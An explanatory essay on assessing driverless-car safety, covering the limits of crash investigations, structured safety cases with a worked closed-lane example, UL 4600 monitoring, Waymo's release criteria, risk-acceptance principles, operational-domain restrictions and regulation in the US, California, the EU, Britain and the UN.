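Investigations can explain how a crash happened, but they can't show how often the same design choice works. Agencies and companies commission them after failures, so the cases leave out the times when, for example, a car correctly ignored a false alarm.

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, according to NTSB's investigators. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of Uber's car. Uber delayed emergency braking to avoid unnecessary hard stops, which can cause rear-end collisions. The delay may have prevented some, but a prevented collision leaves no accident to investigate. The fatal crash shows that the delay was dangerous when the hazard was real, and NTSB's criticism of it is persuasive. Uber would also have needed to count false alarms to measure the delay's overall effect.

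Pulling over after a collision raises the same difficulty. If it prevented a second crash once in 200 collisions and dragged somebody under the car once in 10,000, investigators would study the dragging in detail, while the 50 prevented crashes would go unrecorded. A better design would move the car only after someone had confirmed that nobody was underneath, which would still prevent most of the second crashes.

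After an accident, estimates of how often it will recur can rely on the same assumptions that contributed to it. In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the unmodified aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the several decades the fleet would be in service. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to an MCAS failure. The agency allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened three months later.

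## Safety cases and limits on where vehicles may drive

No company can drive enough miles before deployment to prove that its driverless cars have a low death rate, so every decision to deploy them rests on assumptions, as did the decision to keep the 737 MAX flying. A safety case is a document that sets out these assumptions, with the evidence and reasoning that lead from them to a claim of safety, so that other people can check them. Koopman and Widen note that most developers use wording from a British defence standard, which calls for a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

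### A safety case for closed lanes

A developer that claims its vehicle does not enter closed lanes needs to state the claim as a rate, such as less than one entry per 1,000 closures the vehicle encounters. No amount of testing can show that the vehicle will never enter a closed lane.

Suppose the car can learn about a closure from a data feed of planned roadworks or from its own sensors. It will then enter a closed lane only if both sources miss the closure, or if the planning software drives in despite knowing about it. If the feed misses 10% of closures, the sensors and perception software miss 0.5%, and the planning software ignores 0.02% of known closures, the car's failure rate is about

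0.1 × 0.005 + 0.0002 = 0.0007

or seven per 10,000 closures, which is within the limit. (All these figures are invented.)

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed freeway lanes it meets |
| Argument | It enters only if the feed and the sensors both miss the closure, or if the planning software ignores it |
| Evidence | An audit of the feed, 600 real closures that the sensors all detected, and 15,000 simulated closures that the planning software all avoided |
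| Assumptions | The feed and the sensors miss closures independently, future closures resemble the tested ones, and the software stays the same |
| Observation that would defeat it | Three entries in one week |

By the zero-failure rule, testing the whole car would take about 3,000 real closures without an entry, but this case needs only 600 because simulation supplies the rest of the evidence. This reduction depends on the assumption that feed omissions and sensor misses are independent. Road crews may mark emergency closures less thoroughly than planned ones, and emergency closures are also the ones missing from the feed. If the sensors miss 3% of the unlisted closures, the car enters about 3.2 closed lanes per 1,000, over three times the limit, even if the sensors' overall miss rate is still 0.5%. An assessor should therefore ask for separate test results on unlisted closures.

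If the fleet encounters 100 closures a week and only just satisfies the claim, it will enter a closed lane about once every ten weeks. If the cars failed independently, the chance of three entries in one week would be about one in 6,500. Three Waymo cars entered closed lanes near Burlingame on a single day in November 2026. A company relying on this safety case would have had to give up either the claim or the assumption that its cars fail independently, and either would be a good reason to take its cars off the freeway.

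*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes a structure for safety cases that separates "global" criteria for a fleet's total risk from criteria for particular scenarios. A developer needs both, because a fleet can have an excellent injury record while its cars repeatedly drive into closed lanes.

### UL 4600 and monitoring after launch

UL 4600 is an American safety standard written for autonomous vehicles. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and its supporting systems, and gives developers long lists of unusual conditions to consider. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. A hundred hazards that each cause one death per 10 billion miles may look negligible individually, but together they cause one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for human drivers.

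The standard sets no maximum death rate. Koopman and Widen explain that whoever writes the safety case also defines "safe" in it, so a company has considerable freedom to choose its own pass mark. An assessor therefore has to judge whether the pass mark is reasonable as well as whether the car meets it.

ISO 21448 assumes developers will have removed all unreasonable risk before the first release. UL 4600 allows for considerable uncertainty at that point, so it requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a claim or assumption in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, part of the case is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

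In the closed-lane case, one indicator could be the share of closures missing from the data feed. Over four weeks the fleet would meet 400 closures, and the developer would expect about 40 to be missing. If the true share had doubled, about 80 would be missing, far more than chance could explain. In the same period, the worse feed would cause an average of only about 0.5 entries into closed lanes, so the developer would probably discover the false assumption before any car entered one.

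Indicators can only track assumptions that somebody has written down. Uber's engineers could have counted how often the software reclassified an object, but only if they had realised that safety depended on it.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company decides when to launch new software or expand the operational design domain. Waymo sets performance criteria in specific areas and delays the launch if the car does not meet them. Several levels of management review safety problems, including those that arise on the road.

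*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of the tests. Engineers assemble scenarios for the place where the car will operate and run the new software through all of them in simulation. They add up the collisions and serious injuries and compare the totals with the acceptance criteria. Finally, they compare the results with those of other methods and may change where or on what scale the cars operate without a driver.

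Waymo also uses indicators such as compliance with traffic rules and completed journeys, according to an outside account, *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025). Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions until the cars' record in service can confirm or contradict them.

This is a sensible way to combine incomplete evidence, because simulation and road testing each reveal dangers that the other tends to miss. Managers then judge whether the remaining risk is reasonable. However, a test that counts collisions and injuries is unlikely to reveal violations such as passing a stopped school bus. Whatever criteria Waymo applied to its August 2025 release, it didn't catch the school bus fault.

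### Is a better average enough?

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes several principles that ISO 21448 offers for deciding how much risk to accept. A positive risk balance means that the cars cause less harm than the driving they replace. ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", requires developers to keep reducing risk while further measures are feasible. A fleet with half the death rate of the human driving it replaces has a positive risk balance. But if a cheap software check could prevent a tenth of the remaining deaths, the fleet does not satisfy ALARP until the company adds the check.

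Waymo and Cruise have mainly promoted the first principle, which Koopman and Widen consider insufficient. One reason is that public roads are an open environment, where developers can't list everything a car will meet. Any average they predict before launch is therefore uncertain, and they have to keep finding and closing gaps for as long as the cars are in use.

A driverless car has to enforce its own operating limits. Good average performance within those limits doesn't show what the car will do outside them. Robotaxis have driven through a construction site into wet concrete and have dragged fallen power lines down a street.

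The law also imposes duties that a fleet's average safety doesn't measure. Koopman and Widen imagine a study that finds fewer rear-end collisions among cars that roll through stop signs at clear junctions. Programming a fleet to do this might improve its average safety, but the company would be automating a traffic offence. It could also be liable for negligence if a car hit a pedestrian whom its sensors had missed. NHTSA already enforces safety this way to some extent, since it acts on specific dangerous behaviours and has not historically considered a vehicle's net effect on risk.

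Finally, an average can hide a shift of risk onto one group, such as pedestrians or emergency workers at roadside crash scenes.

The argument for judging by net lives saved is that restrictions can also cause deaths. Gus Bilirakis, who chairs a US House subcommittee, calls autonomous vehicles "a tool to save lives by reducing human error" in Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

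Suppose driverless cars could take over 100 billion miles of American driving a year. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about 1,090 deaths over that distance. A fleet that was 20% safer would save 218 lives a year, so keeping it off the road for five years, until it was 80% safer, would lead to 1,090 more deaths. If the cars would have improved just as quickly while in service, the delay would have no benefit to offset those deaths.

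The calculation assumes that regulators know the fleet is 20% safer, but demonstrating this takes about 11 billion miles of driving. It also leaves out how the public might react to an early failure. The later fleet would save 872 lives a year, so if a serious crash led to a two-year ban on it, 1,744 lives would be lost, more than early deployment had saved. These uncertainties favour gradual expansion over a long wait or an immediate full-scale launch.

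Net lives saved seems to be the right main test of whether a fleet should operate at all, but passing it doesn't excuse a company for leaving a known fault in its cars when it can fix it. Koopman and Widen's position is compatible with this, because they would accept a positive risk balance as one of several constraints. The two views conflict when meeting a constraint makes travel more dangerous overall. For example, taking robotaxis off freeways protects road crews, but it may also move the cars or their passengers onto ordinary streets, where human drivers have more than twice as many fatal crashes per mile as on freeways.

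### Restrictions in place of capability

A company can make its cars safer by restricting what they do, without improving their software. If a car has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles in dry weather and 5 in heavy rain, and drives a tenth of its miles in heavy rain, its average is 0.95. Keeping it parked in heavy rain would reduce the average to 0.5.

Keeping robotaxis off the road in rain improves the company's record but may not benefit the public. If human drivers have eight injury crashes per million miles in the same rain, passengers who drive themselves instead will be at greater risk than they were in the robotaxi.

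| Restriction | Main cost | What the car must still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer roads or shorter hours | Lost trips and longer routes | Know its location and the time |
| Lower speed | Slower journeys, and conflict with faster traffic | Notice when it should slow down |
| Stopping when unsure | Blocked traffic and emergency vehicles | Recognise its own uncertainty |
| Help from remote staff | Wages, delays and human mistakes | Ask in time and wait safely |

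Lower speed is especially useful because it reduces both the chance and the severity of a crash. With a half-second delay and braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 35 miles per hour but only 16 metres from 25.

Caution can also make a car impractical. Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, describes a car following another at a distance that is adequate under common safety rules. The car in front changes lanes, revealing a broken-down truck. At 30 metres per second, and with the same brakes as before, the following car needs 90 metres to stop. If both cars can brake equally hard, a gap of 15 metres is enough when the car in front brakes, but it is far too short to stop for the hidden truck. Always leaving 90 metres would solve the problem, but other drivers would constantly move into the gap. A person might notice the truck before the car in front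 changes lanes, and slow down only then. Software could do the same, but Wolf points out that its safety would then depend on perception, which is often unreliable.

Stopping involves a similar choice. Suppose that continuing through a confusing scene has a one-in-500 chance of causing a collision, while stopping has a one-in-10,000 chance on a quiet street and a one-in-100 chance on a freeway. The car should then stop on the street, but on the freeway it should keep moving until it finds a safer place. A rule to stop whenever the software is unsure would therefore be dangerous on the freeway. Koopman and Widen also suggest that robotaxis should avoid a road where another is already stuck, so that one stopped car does not lead to a blockage.

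### Recognising the edge of the domain

A restriction works only if the car can detect when it applies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Union's main rule for driverless vehicles, requires a car to recognise conditions such as rain, fog, light levels and lane markings, and to anticipate when it will leave its domain. The car must stop safely when it reaches the edge of that domain.

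Software that detects unsuitable conditions will miss some and raise false alarms about others. Suppose a car is outside its domain for 1% of its driving time, and its software detects this 90% of the time but also raises a false alarm during 1% of ordinary driving. In 10,000 minutes of driving, the software would detect 90 of the 100 minutes outside the domain and raise false alarms in 99 minutes of ordinary driving, so over half of its alarms would be false. Making the software less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but increase the misses.

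Some limits don't need this kind of judgement. A map can keep a car off freeways, a clock can keep it parked at night, and a speed limiter works in any weather. But a car can't avoid closed lanes unless it knows where they are. Waymo's cars lacked that ability, so the company withdrew them from freeways altogether. That restriction is much wider, but the cars can reliably follow it.

The hardest limits to enforce are those that designers don't know about. A car whose perception system misses people in yellow clothing can't detect that it has left its domain and stop, because nothing in its data marks yellow clothing as a limit. Narrowing the domain reduces the capability a car needs, but the car still has to recognise unfamiliar situations.

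### Which rules require a safety case

Rules differ widely on whether a company must present a safety case and on who checks it:

| Jurisdiction | Requirement in late 2026 | Standard of safety |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No mandatory safety case | No defect that poses an unreasonable risk |
| California | A described safety case, which the state reviews | No unreasonable risk, which the rules leave undefined |
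| European Union | A documented safety argument, which an approval authority assesses | No more risk than manual driving in comparable services |
| Britain | No full authorisation scheme yet | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers |
| United Nations (Regulation 185) | A safety case, once the rule takes effect | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver |

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal regulators mostly intervene after a defect appears. NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments, but these are voluntary and the agency does not approve them, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case and override state laws on autonomous vehicles. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objects in Smart Cities Dive that companies would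 not have to routinely submit their safety cases to the government. This is a serious weakness, because the main advantage of a written argument is that outsiders can challenge it.

California adopted stricter rules in April 2026. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must describe its safety case and the supporting evidence, and update that description when it asks to change how its cars operate. The state may consult outside experts. It can also limit a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather it drives in, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

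Most manufacturers must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that this conflicts with research showing that companies need hundreds of millions of miles to prove their cars safe. Even 100,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about 30 per million miles, which is about 16 times the human rate for reported crashes. The test miles can reveal a very unsafe car, but most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

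The European Union requires manufacturers to document their safety argument, and the authorities check it through audits and tests. The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which at 25 miles per hour is a little over a third of the 2013 American rate. Demonstrating that rate by the zero-failure rule would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, the most of one type that can be registered in the EU each year, would need to run day and night for 2.3 years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that registration limit only for automated parking.

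The EU's definition of unreasonable risk is close to a positive risk balance. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) criticises the definition for not making clear how anything other than net accident statistics should count. But the regulation also contains constraints of the kind Koopman and Widen want. For example, cars must obey traffic rules and must not put their passengers' lives ahead of other people's.

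Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 set the standard for self-driving vehicles as that of a careful and competent driver, but the government planned to start the full authorisation scheme only in the second half of 2027. Under a non-binding code of practice, companies running trials should prepare a safety case.

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved global rules in June 2026 that require safety cases, audited safety management and monitoring after launch. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said they were expected to enter into force within about a month. But a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, so the regulation can't take effect before late January 2027. A parallel set of rules covers countries such as the United States, which decide for themselves whether to adopt them.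 Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations.

Regulation 185 leaves manufacturers some freedom to interpret "competent and careful". In May 2026 the British government proposed guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), that would let manufacturers compare the car with a model of a human driver or assess its behaviour directly. The choice could matter in a case like the Santa Monica collision, where Waymo's car did better than a modelled driver but may still have been going too fast for a street outside a school.
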